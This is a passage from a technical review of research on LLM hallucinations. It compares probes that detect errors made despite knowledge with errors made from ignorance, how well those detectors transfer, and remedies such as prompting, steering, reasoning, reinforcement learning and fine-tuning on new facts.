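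The failure of prompting is more informative, because neither prompt uses the scores used to select the errors. The probe's small drop suggests that the hidden states contain signs of error that the output probabilities don't show. Extra training examples helped only slightly, and Simhi and colleagues call the problem an open challenge.

A method that refused every question would get a perfect CM-Score of 1. *HACK* therefore also reports how well each method handles right answers, which a cautious detector can easily suppress along with the errors.

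## Whether a detector for one kind of error catches the other

A detector trained on one set of wrong answers often does worse on another set. If it keeps working, researchers say that it transfers, but they use the word for four different changes between training and testing:

- **Prompt:** the same model makes its errors after a different instruction or story.
- **Subject domain:** the questions move from general trivia to law or medicine, for example.
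- **Model:** the detector learns from one model's answers and has to judge another's.
- **Error type:** the detector learns from errors made in ignorance and has to catch errors made despite knowledge, or the reverse.

Good transfer across prompts or models is weak evidence that a detector will transfer across error types, because a detector can handle one of these changes and fail on another.

### Separating correct answers from both kinds of error

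Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of a model's answer to sort answers into three groups: correct answers to known questions, errors despite knowledge (HK+) and errors from ignorance (HK−). They used up to 1,000 answers from each group, 70% for training and the rest for testing. On TriviaQA, the probes classified 60% to 70% of answers correctly when the prompt contained false sample answers (Snowballing) and about 50% in the milder settings. Random guessing would classify a third correctly.

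These figures don't establish that a probe can recognise all three groups. Suppose a probe identified every HK− error but could only guess whether any other answer was correct or HK+. It would correctly classify the third of answers that are HK− and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 67%. A probe that separated correct answers from errors perfectly, but could only guess which kind each error was, would also score 67%. Counting how often the probe mistakes each group for another would show which of these cases its behaviour more closely resembles.

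When the probes only had to separate the two kinds of error, their accuracy sometimes came close to 80% under Snowballing, compared with 50% for guessing. In the milder settings they did worse but stayed above chance. HK− errors are much more common, which makes even 80% accuracy less useful. Under Snowballing, Llama made 1,675 HK+ errors and 7,356 HK− errors on TriviaQA. A classifier that sorted 80% of each kind correctly would label 2,811 of these errors as HK+, and more than half of those would be HK−.

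Snowballing may be the easiest setting because a probe could detect that the model is continuing a list of false answers rather than that it failed to recall a fact. The probe can't infer the label from the prompt alone, since Simhi and colleagues put similar prompts before the answers in all three groups.

### Detection rates for associated and unassociated errors

Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject, and unassociated ones, which hardly do. They trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, tested it on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits of the data. They also tested a score based on how well five sampled answers agreed. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3-8B.

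| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Mistral gave similar results, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the hidden state of the last token. At a middle cut-off, a detector for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers, while a detector for associated errors caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32%.

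Part of this gap comes from how Cheang and colleagues defined the two types. Every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, and such errors tend to have concentrated probabilities, which may be why detecting them from the answer's probability worked no better than chance. Unassociated errors are easy to detect from attention partly because the researchers selected them for a weak link to the subject.

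The hidden state of the last token is less affected by this problem, but the probe that reads it still reached only 0.69 on associated errors. These errors come from much the same internal process as correct recall, so there is little difference for the probe to detect. Agreement among samples did better than the probability of a single answer, which suggests that the model's answers are slightly less consistent on associated errors than on facts it recalls correctly.

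### What an overall score conceals

Most detectors are trained on an unsorted mixture of errors. When Cheang and colleagues mixed both types in training, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Associated errors resemble correct answers, so a probe trained to catch them has to move its boundary into a region full of correct answers. Some of the drop may instead come from training on fewer unassociated errors, since the mixed set still contained only 1,000 errors in total. Training on 1,000 of each type would show how much of the drop comes from mixing.

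A mixed test set can also make a detector look better than it is on the rarer type. If both types are compared with the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC (all errors) = p × AUROC (associated) + (1 − p) × AUROC (unassociated)

Here p is the share of errors that are associated, 16% for Llama. The probability of the answer would therefore have an overall AUROC of 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86, or about 0.80, even though it does no better than chance on associated errors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on the other type would have an overall AUROC of 0.89.

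A change in the mix of errors can look like poor transfer. By the same formula, if 60% of the errors in a new domain were associated, the detector that scores 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on the other type would drop from 0.89 to 0.79 overall without getting worse at either. This could easily happen with questions about famous people, where associated errors are a larger share of the total. If a study reports only one score per domain, readers can't tell whether the mix of errors changed or the detector stopped working.

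The formula applies equally to HK+ and HK− errors. On TriviaQA with a truthful instruction, only about a tenth of Llama's errors were HK+. At that ratio, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on HK− errors and 0.5 on HK+ errors would still score about 0.9 overall, and training on such data puts little weight on detecting HK+ errors.

### Training on one type and testing on the other

The most direct test would be to train a probe on HK− errors and correct answers, evaluate it on HK+ errors, and then do the reverse. The 2024 paper by Simhi and colleagues does not report this test, although their datasets contain the examples needed for it.

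Cheang and colleagues come closest to testing this, with an experiment on refusal. They trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. They then repeated the training with associated errors in place of unassociated ones.

| Errors used in training | Refusals on unassociated errors | Refusals on associated errors |
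|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and it refused questions with associated errors no more often than that. The training therefore did not help it pick out associated errors. Training on associated errors did not work well even for new errors of the same type.

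The experiment tests refusal, which is not quite the same as testing a detector, because a model that refuses has to decide before it writes an answer, whereas a probe can also use the answer. The two types of error also differ from HK− and HK+, because an associated error may concern a fact that the model never learned. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a detector trained mostly on errors from ignorance will catch errors made despite knowledge.

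*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2025) used hidden states to predict what type of error a model would make. The types describe how a model's answers vary over many attempts at the same question, for example whether it repeats one wrong answer or gives many different ones. These types reflect certainty more than knowledge, so a probe could predict them well and still fail to distinguish HK+ from HK− errors.

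### Verbal, semantic and internal signals

Kim and colleagues also compared their seven uncertainty-based detectors by how they measure uncertainty. Verbal methods use the model's statements about its own confidence, semantic methods use disagreement among sampled answers, and latent methods use the model's internal states. Verbal methods were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no hedges. Latent methods detected confabulations more often than semantic illusions, regardless of how many paraphrases the researchers used to assign the labels.

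These groups are small, with only two verbal methods, one of which also counts as latent. The methods' miss rates for confabulations also varied widely, averaging 34% with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. These detection rates count only wrong answers, so a method that flagged nearly every answer would score well. Comparing one method's results on two types of error is safer than comparing two methods, because the method's cut-off is the same for both types.

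A method's purpose poorly predicted what it detected. Of the 14 methods that Kim and colleagues tested, those that assume the model has the relevant knowledge were better at detecting confabulations, semantic illusions and expressed uncertainty than those that assume it does not. Methods that bring in outside knowledge detected all three at similar rates, so they would often look up facts that the model could have produced itself.

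The methods missed 34% of confabulations before the model was invited to say "I don't know" and 50% afterwards, although the methods themselves had not changed. Most confabulations had moved into the expressed-uncertainty category, where the methods missed 31% of errors. Weighted by each group's share of all errors (4% for the remaining confabulations and 32% for expressed uncertainty), the two miss rates average 33%, very close to the original 34%. The original category therefore seems to have combined many fairly detectable errors with a few that were hard to detect.

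The 50% is imprecise because the difficult group is small. The standard deviation across the seven methods was 34 points, so another set of methods could easily have a quite different average.

### Whether the three studies agree

The three studies seem to disagree about errors from ignorance, probably because they cover different errors. Cheang and colleagues could detect unassociated errors from the probability of the answer alone, while Kim and colleagues found that uncertainty-based methods missed half of the confabulations that remained after the model was invited to say "I don't know". A model that makes unassociated errors would probably often accept that invitation, so some of the remaining confabulations may well be associated errors.

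The finding that latent methods catch confabulations better than semantic illusions fits the results of Cheang and colleagues if semantic illusions more often involve familiar subjects. Neither study measured whether they do, but it is plausible, because an error counts as a semantic illusion only if the model gives the right answer at least once, and models know more about famous people.

Simhi and colleagues' probe results are also consistent with this. A probe that detects how familiar a subject is to the model could separate many HK− errors from the other answers. It would be less effective at separating HK+ errors, because by definition the model can answer those questions.

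Cheang and colleagues argue that detectors mostly respond to whether the model is using something it has learned about the subject, which would explain all three sets of results. Such a detector would catch many errors from ignorance but miss an HK− error in which the model relies on a strong but wrong association. It would catch an HK+ error if the changed prompt had stopped the model from using what it knows about the subject. To test this, researchers could label the same errors in all three ways and compare a detector's results within each combination of labels.

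### New prompts and new subjects

Detectors of HK+ errors transfer well across prompts. Simhi and colleagues (2024) trained probes to separate HK+ errors from correct answers under Snowballing and tested them on the Alice-Bob story. At layer 15, these probes were on average about 5 points less accurate than probes trained on the Alice-Bob story itself. In *HACK*, they found that accuracy fell by less than 5 points when probes were transferred between the Truthful, Persona, Alice-Bob and Realistic settings. They conclude that the errors share an underlying mechanism.

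A loss of 5 points matters more when a probe's accuracy starts closer to chance. If a probe is right 70% of the time and guessing gives 50%, the loss removes a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Transfer would look better than it is if the same question could appear in training under one prompt and in testing under another. Roughly half of the errors in one setting recur in another, so a probe could do well partly by recognising the questions. Using each question only in training or only in testing, whatever the prompt, would prevent this.

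Transfer across subject domains looks much worse in one study. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested classifiers that use the activity of individual neurons in a model's MLPs. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the study trained a separate classifier on each of six domains and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the classifiers' advantage over guessing fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%. The paper describes the loss of discriminative power as about 28%, which uses an AUROC of 0 as the baseline.

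The six domains also involve different tasks:

| Domain | Task | AUROC within the domain | AUROC after training on general trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Answering trivia questions | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Law | Identifying the holding of a court case | 0.796 | 0.582 |
| Finance | Classifying the sentiment of financial news | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | Answering school science questions | 0.802 | 0.604 |
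| Morality | Judging everyday actions | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Code | Finding security flaws | 0.585 | 0.510 |

A model that labels a positive sentence as neutral has not hallucinated in the sense used here. Moving from trivia to sentiment also changes the subject, the task and the form of the answer. Transfer between different domains was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains require structured reasoning, but both datasets also use multiple-choice questions, which is a simpler explanation.

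Some classifiers did much worse than chance in a new domain. One trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements, so it usually gave right answers a higher error score than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as interference between domains. But the result would look the same if the classifier had learned from the code dataset that "yes" was usually wrong, and "yes" was usually right in the moral judgement dataset.

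The choice of neurons may also contribute. The classifiers selected a few neurons from hundreds of thousands, using about 1,000 questions per domain. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, the two sets of neurons had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.47. If the selection is partly arbitrary even within a domain, a classifier would probably perform somewhat worse in a new one.

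Probes that read whole hidden states generalized better in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). Obeso, Arditi and colleagues asked models for long, detailed answers and had Claude check the names, dates, citations and other specifics with web search. They trained probes to flag the unsupported ones as the model wrote them. For Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on general factual prompts and the same on medical prompts that were not in its training data. It even reached 0.86 on mathematics problems, which contain few such entities.

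How well the probes transferred depended more on the length of the answers than on their subject. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below trivia-trained probes on short trivia answers. Probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below long-answer probes on long answers, even when Obeso and colleagues gave them more examples. The probes in the studies of HK+ and HK− learn from answers of a few tokens, so they may also do worse on long answers.

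The labels in this study are imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the checking procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues also did not sort errors by whether the model knew the right answer, so it is unclear from their results whether the probes would do equally well on HK+ errors.

### Learning from another model's errors

Simhi and colleagues argue that a detector of HK+ errors needs training data from the model it will monitor. They compared probes trained on a model's own HK+ errors with probes trained on a generic dataset, which gives each question a right answer and a plausible wrong one. For example, it asks which instrument the band leader Count Basie mainly played, with "Piano" as the right answer and "Trumpet" as the wrong one. Both datasets used the false sample answers of the Snowballing setting. The researchers tested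 whether each probe could separate the model's own HK+ errors from its correct answers, and the probes trained on generic data always did worse.

Obeso and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They trained probes for five models and tested each probe on text written by the other four models. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe was tested on its own model's text. A probe for Mistral also did about as well when trained on Llama's text as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02.

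The two studies use "another model's data" to mean different things. Obeso and colleagues trained on errors that a model made while trying to answer. In their generic dataset, Simhi and colleagues used wrong answers that they had asked Mistral to write. A probe trained on those answers learns how a model's hidden states look when it reads a wrong answer supplied to it, which may differ from how they look when it makes a mistake. Even the probe for Mistral gained nothing from Mistral having written the wrong answers.

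The tests also differ, because Simhi and colleagues tested only HK+ errors, while Obeso and colleagues tested all unsupported details, many of which may come from ignorance. The comparison by Obeso and colleagues therefore doesn't show that generic data would work for HK+. The comparison by Simhi and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of using another model's data, because the generic dataset changes where the wrong answers came from, whether they were real mistakes, and whether the model knew the right ones. Training a probe for Mistral on Llama's HK+ errors and testing it on Mistral's would change only where the wrong answers came from.

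Unlike a probe on the model that wrote a text, a second model judging that text has no access to the first model's hidden states, so it can only assess the text using what it has learned itself. Obeso and colleagues found that larger models made better judges and that text from larger models was harder to judge. They suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise that a larger one is right. The larger models' probes also had more trainable parameters, which may explain part of their advantage.

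A second model could catch HK+ errors better than a probe on the first model. The models that Simhi and colleagues tested know many of the same facts but make most of their HK+ errors on different questions. When Mistral places the Java Trench in the Pacific, a model that would have answered "Indian Ocean" may recognise the mistake, even if Mistral's hidden states look much as they do when it is right. A second model would help less with errors from ignorance, since models of similar size often lack the same facts. Obeso and colleagues could check this by applying the six-answer test to the short trivia answers in their data and comparing the two kinds of error.

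## Getting the right answer out when the model has it

If a model has stored a fact but fails to give it, a remedy does not have to supply the fact. Researchers have tried to get the right answer from the model's own weights by adding an instruction to the prompt, steering the hidden states, letting the model reason before it answers, or training it to recall more of what it has stored.

### Asking for accurate answers

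The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Simhi and colleagues tried an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise" on 500 errors of each kind for each model, dataset and setting. It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge (HK+) and about 1% to 3% of those made from ignorance (HK−).

The top of the first range depends on one model, Mistral, and one wording of the instruction. Mistral corrected about half of its HK+ errors after prompts with false sample answers, but only 16% to 18% when the researchers paraphrased the instruction. With the paraphrase, the whole HK+ range fell to 8%–26%. Simhi and colleagues write that the phrasing is not crucial, but it changed the size of the gap, though not its direction.

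The meaning of the sentence may matter less than the change it makes to the prompt. In the Truthful setting, the prompt already included an instruction to be accurate when the model made its errors, yet adding nearly the same instruction again corrected 17% to 34% of them. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead would show how much of the improvement comes from the meaning.

HK− errors are so common that even a small correction rate can matter. For Llama on Natural Questions in the Truthful setting, the instruction corrected 16.6% of HK+ errors and 2.0% of HK− errors. At those rates, it would correct about 140 HK+ errors and 295 HK− errors among all of Llama's errors in that setting. The HK− estimate is rough because it is based on only ten corrected answers out of 500.

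The test also leaves out questions the model already answered correctly, and an added instruction could make some of those answers wrong. On TriviaQA, the same calculation gives about 280 corrected errors, counting both kinds, while Llama had 14,987 right answers in that setting. If the instruction turned 1.9% of those into errors, there would be no net gain. That could easily happen, since Llama got 5.3% of its known questions wrong when the researchers first switched to the Truthful prompts.

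### Steering towards right answers

Simhi and colleagues used steering to check their labels, but it is also a remedy. The formula in *HACK* is

E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here E is the output of one attention head, F is its average output for right answers, H is its average output for hallucinations, and α sets the strength of the steering. If the output had only two numbers, with F = (0.6, 0.2) and H = (0.4, 0.3), then F − H would be (0.2, −0.1). With α = 5, steering would add (1.0, −0.5) to E for every question. Simhi and colleagues steered the 48 heads whose outputs best separated hallucinations from right answers.

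On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. The table compares steering with the instruction in the Truthful setting.

| Model | HK+ corrected by instruction | HK+ corrected by steering | HK− corrected by instruction | HK− corrected by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.2% | 19.8% | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.4% | 16.8% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
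| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 27.4% | 17.9% | 1.6% | 7.4% |

The one sentence corrected HK+ errors about as well as steering did, and clearly better for Mistral. Steering corrected roughly three to five times the share of HK− errors that the sentence did, so its effect differed less between the two kinds of error. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different samples, and the steering tests had at most about 200 errors of each kind.

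### The circularity problem

By definition, the model answered every HK+ question correctly six times in the plain format and every HK− question wrongly six times. With greedy decoding, removing the added text and restoring the three original sample questions would therefore correct all of the HK+ errors and none of the HK− errors. This would beat every method in the two papers, but only because the researchers sorted the questions by how the model answered them in that format.

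The same objection applies more weakly to any remedy that partly restores the model's behaviour in the plain format. An instruction or a steering vector could correct more HK+ errors just by doing that, so the gap is weak evidence about what the model has stored.

The modest success rates are more informative than the gap. For every HK+ error, there is a prompt that works, yet the instruction failed on at least half of these errors in nearly every test, and steering failed on about four-fifths. So even when a model can answer a question under some prompt, a general-purpose remedy may not bring out the answer. The low HK− rates are also informative, because the definition of HK− does not rule out a new prompt correcting those errors.

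Restoring the plain format would not be a good remedy in practice either, because that format causes errors of its own. Simhi and colleagues label a question HK− if the model gets it wrong six times in the plain format, even if the model gets it right after an instruction. If they had tested knowledge with the Truthful prompts and looked for errors with the plain one, they would have labeled some of these questions HK+, and adding the instruction would have been the perfect remedy.

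Kim and colleagues face a similar objection because they define a confabulation as an error that no tested rewording corrects. Remedies based on prompting might therefore seem bound to fail on confabulations. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods they evaluated were given only the original prompt, not the rewordings or the labels, and that methods that do not use paraphrases also correct a smaller share of confabulations than of semantic illusions. Their seven uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. These methods missed about a third of each kind, so they corrected roughly 19% of all semantic illusions and 3% of all confabulations.

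The reply shows that the methods did not exploit the labelling prompts, but it does not remove the effect of selection. The model got each confabulation wrong under every condition tested, so almost any further attempt is likely to fail, but one more paraphrase would correct the median semantic illusion 13% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. That range is a better baseline for the 29.5% than zero, and the methods seem to beat it, although the average success rate of a paraphrase may be higher than the median.

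The seven methods also differed widely in how many confabulations they corrected. The standard deviation was 7.3 percentage points around an average of 3.9%, so most must have corrected almost none while one or two did much better. Kim and colleagues leave open whether methods that work on internal states can retrieve facts that prompting cannot. NoVo, one such method that was not among the seven, ranks a set of candidate answers that may already include the right one.

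### Reasoning before answering

Calderon and colleagues avoid much of the circularity because they use one set of tasks to label a fact as encoded and another to test thinking. Their definitions don't guarantee that thinking will help more with encoded facts.

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that the model had not encoded, according to the paper's text, or 5% to 15%, according to a figure caption.

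Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points when the facts were rare and 11.3 points when they were popular. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

The comparison between encoded and unencoded facts still favours the encoded ones. Under the four-question rule, GPT-5 had passed both direct or both reverse questions for roughly three-quarters of the encoded facts it failed, so thinking only had to correct its answers to the other pair. A model probably fails all four questions more often for unencoded facts. It would be fairer to compare facts on which the model missed the same number of questions.

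The strongest models also had few unencoded facts to recover. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode about 41 of the 2,150 facts, so a recovery rate of 5% to 20% would mean recovering only two to eight.

### Why reasoning helps with a single fact

Answering a question about where a band first played takes no multi-step deduction, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made the models more consistently correct on the same question. They therefore reject the idea that reasoning helps mainly by making answers more varied and giving the model more chances to be right.

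*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two other explanations with models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. It measured the share of questions a model got right at least once in up to 100 samples. Reasoning raised this share for all three models on both datasets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA. The paper found no evidence that reasoning helped more with multi-step questions than with simple ones.

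The first explanation is that reasoning gives the model extra computation, because each token it writes gives it another pass through its layers before it answers, whatever the token means. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which asks simple questions built from templates. Writing the phrase once helped less than repeating it, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens of filler and fell with longer filler.

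Gekhman and colleagues report an expected accuracy with real reasoning of 27.9% on the first dataset and 56.9% on the second. If those figures cover the same questions, meaningless filler produced about three-quarters of the gain on the first dataset and nearly nine-tenths on the second. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the content of the reasoning, but they base this on many samples per question rather than a single answer.

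That second explanation, which they call factual priming, is that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall. They extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a new prompt. This list helped considerably more than filler of similar length, even with reasoning switched off.

In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave it only the first nine kings, and it again named Birendra. When they gave it filler text instead, it named the seventh king. The list reduces the question to who followed the ninth king, but the model still has to supply the name.

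Gekhman and colleagues did not sort the questions by whether the model knew the answer. Their experiments therefore help explain how reasoning aids recall, but not how much of the benefit comes from reducing HK+ errors and how much from reducing HK− errors.

### When reasoning adds errors

A model can state false facts while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also written the reasoning, check each fact using web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

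Much of this difference could arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. To account for this, the researchers plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate without them. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, and the researchers take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts do harm. But some success rates came from as few as ten reasoning texts, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis would pull the slope below 1 even if false facts had no effect. The average difference within each question would be a better measure.

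On SimpleQA-Verified, selecting reasoning texts that state facts would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%. Keeping only those whose facts are all correct would raise it to 31.3%, but checking the facts requires a web search, and a system that can search could look up the answer itself.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned and found that, for most of them, longer reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy. This is compatible with the results of Calderon and colleagues, who compared thinking with no thinking rather than longer thinking with shorter.

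Longer reasoning also changed how often models answered. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned more than eight times as long, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned for less time. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but 93% of the errors that disappeared became refusals, not right answers. If a model lacks a fact, longer reasoning may therefore turn an "I don't know" into a hallucination from ignorance.

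Zhao and colleagues see signs of confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b. In one case it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" while inventing support for the date, which was wrong. They also report that with more reasoning, wrong answers appear earlier in the text, on average 17% of the way through instead of 46%. But 17% of a text eight times as long is about three times as many tokens as 46% of the shorter one, so the wrong answers did not appear after fewer tokens.

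Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limited gains. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, cannot be inferred from anything else. A fixed model can only use the information in its weights and the prompt, so more computation cannot add information about such a fact. This limit applies fully to errors from ignorance, but reasoning may still correct errors despite knowledge, because the information is already in the weights.

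### Training a model to recall more

Models may not reason about facts as well as they could, since developers have mostly trained their reasoning on mathematics and code. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to factual questions for four reasoning models, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. They then used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-20b for right answers to TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions.

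Ma and Hewitt could not easily tell how the reasoning had improved. The trained model often stated the right answer earlier instead of reasoning more deeply. They did not separate questions by whether the model already held the answer.

*Beyond Reasoning* comes closer to reporting results by type of error. It trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer without reasoning, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 percentage points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers changed it by less than 3 points. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers, with no training, helped only slightly, because voting cannot help when the most common answer is wrong.

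Before training, the researchers had sampled 128 answers to every test question. *Beyond Reasoning* reports how many of the models' original errors the training corrected, grouped by how often the right answer had appeared in those samples:

| Right answers in 128 samples | Chance that one sample was right | Errors corrected by training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to 0% | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | 7–12.5% | About 52% |
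| 65 or more | Over 50% | About 84% |

The bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because sampling once more would have corrected over half of those errors anyway. Training helped most in the middle row, where the model could produce the right answer but rarely did.

Nearly all the errors in the top row would count as HK− under the six-answer test. The researchers conclude that training brought out facts that the models had stored but suppressed. The models may instead have learned what kind of answer the dataset calls for and so guessed better. On PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects, ordinary fine-tuning improved two of the models about three-quarters as much as reinforcement learning did, and the third nearly as much. Improvements that carried over between datasets are some evidence against the guessing explanation, but different datasets can call for similar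 kinds of answers.

Reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, where the models initially answered only 4% to 5% of questions correctly. The researchers attribute this to a lack of right answers to reward. The models may also never have stored most of these facts, which would leave little for training to bring out.

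## Supplying the fact or declining to answer when the model lacks it

If a model has never stored a fact, remedies that add no facts can do little more than improve its guesses. The fact has to come from the prompt or from further training. If neither is possible, the model should decline to answer.

### Adding text to the prompt

A retrieval system searches documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Of the 14 methods that Kim and colleagues tested, the three that bring in outside knowledge were the only group to correct a clear share of confabulations, the errors that no tested rewording fixes. They corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while methods that change the decoding or check a finished answer corrected almost none.

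The 20% barely fell when Kim and colleagues increased the number of paraphrases behind the labels from one to 30. Each added paraphrase removes some errors that another wording would have corrected. If these methods only gave the model another try, they should do worse as paraphrases are added. The steady result suggests that they did supply some missing facts.

The same methods corrected a larger share of semantic illusions, which some rewording does fix. One likely reason is that related details in a passage may help the model recall a fact it has stored, even if the passage doesn't contain the answer. If the fact is missing from the weights, the passage has to contain it.

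Retrieved text often won't contain the fact a model lacks. For example, a search about the pipers in "The Twelve Days of Christmas" could return a history of the song that never lists the gifts. DRAG, one of the three methods, gives a small model evidence from a larger one. This is unlikely to help if the larger model lacks the fact too. Kim and colleagues recommend checking whether the added text supplies what the model is missing.

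Models usually use a fact well once it is in the prompt. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, gave 14 models short documents in which they had replaced one value with a visible redaction marker, and asked for that value. The models answered almost perfectly when the value was restored, but their results varied widely when it was missing. The lowest-scoring model's result implies that it stated an invented value without qualification for about half of the documents or more. The gap would probably be harder for a model to notice in real retrieval, because an irrelevant passage carries no redaction marker.

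### Training on new facts

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, could instead put the fact in the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test of fine-tuning on examples that contain facts new to the model.

They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions about 12 types of fact, such as where a place is. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different example questions, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers from each prompt. A fact counted as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and as highly known if all ten greedy answers were right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the trained models on other questions.

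The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. It then fell as the model learned the rest. A linear formula fitted the results well:

Accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of it lowers the score by about 4 points. The measured fall from the peak was 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

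The training can reduce accuracy on well-known facts far more than these averages show. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, down from 95.6% at the early peak. Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on types of fact absent from the training data. Judged by the original model's knowledge, the new errors on highly known questions are errors despite knowledge, so trying to teach a model new facts can cause hallucinations about others.

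Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or by removing unknown facts from the training data. Both methods work because the model learns few or none of the new facts, so neither helps if the aim is to teach the model those facts.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against the alternative that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

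Researchers trained small open models to match invented places with real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both sets completely. After a million new facts, accuracy on facts the models already knew had fallen by 39 points with the name-like places and by at most 4 points with the identifiers. Replacing parts of the names with random characters gave intermediate results. With 10,000 new facts, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the invented names became more similar to real cities in the model's hidden states.

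Their explanation treats the model as a memory in which similar names share storage. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then also changes the score that the model gives to Greece when someone asks about Milan:

Change in score = η × a × ρ

Here η is the learning rate, a depends on the two answers, and ρ measures how much the hidden states for Bergadena and Milan overlap. With many new facts, the damage depends on the number of new facts multiplied by the average of ρ².

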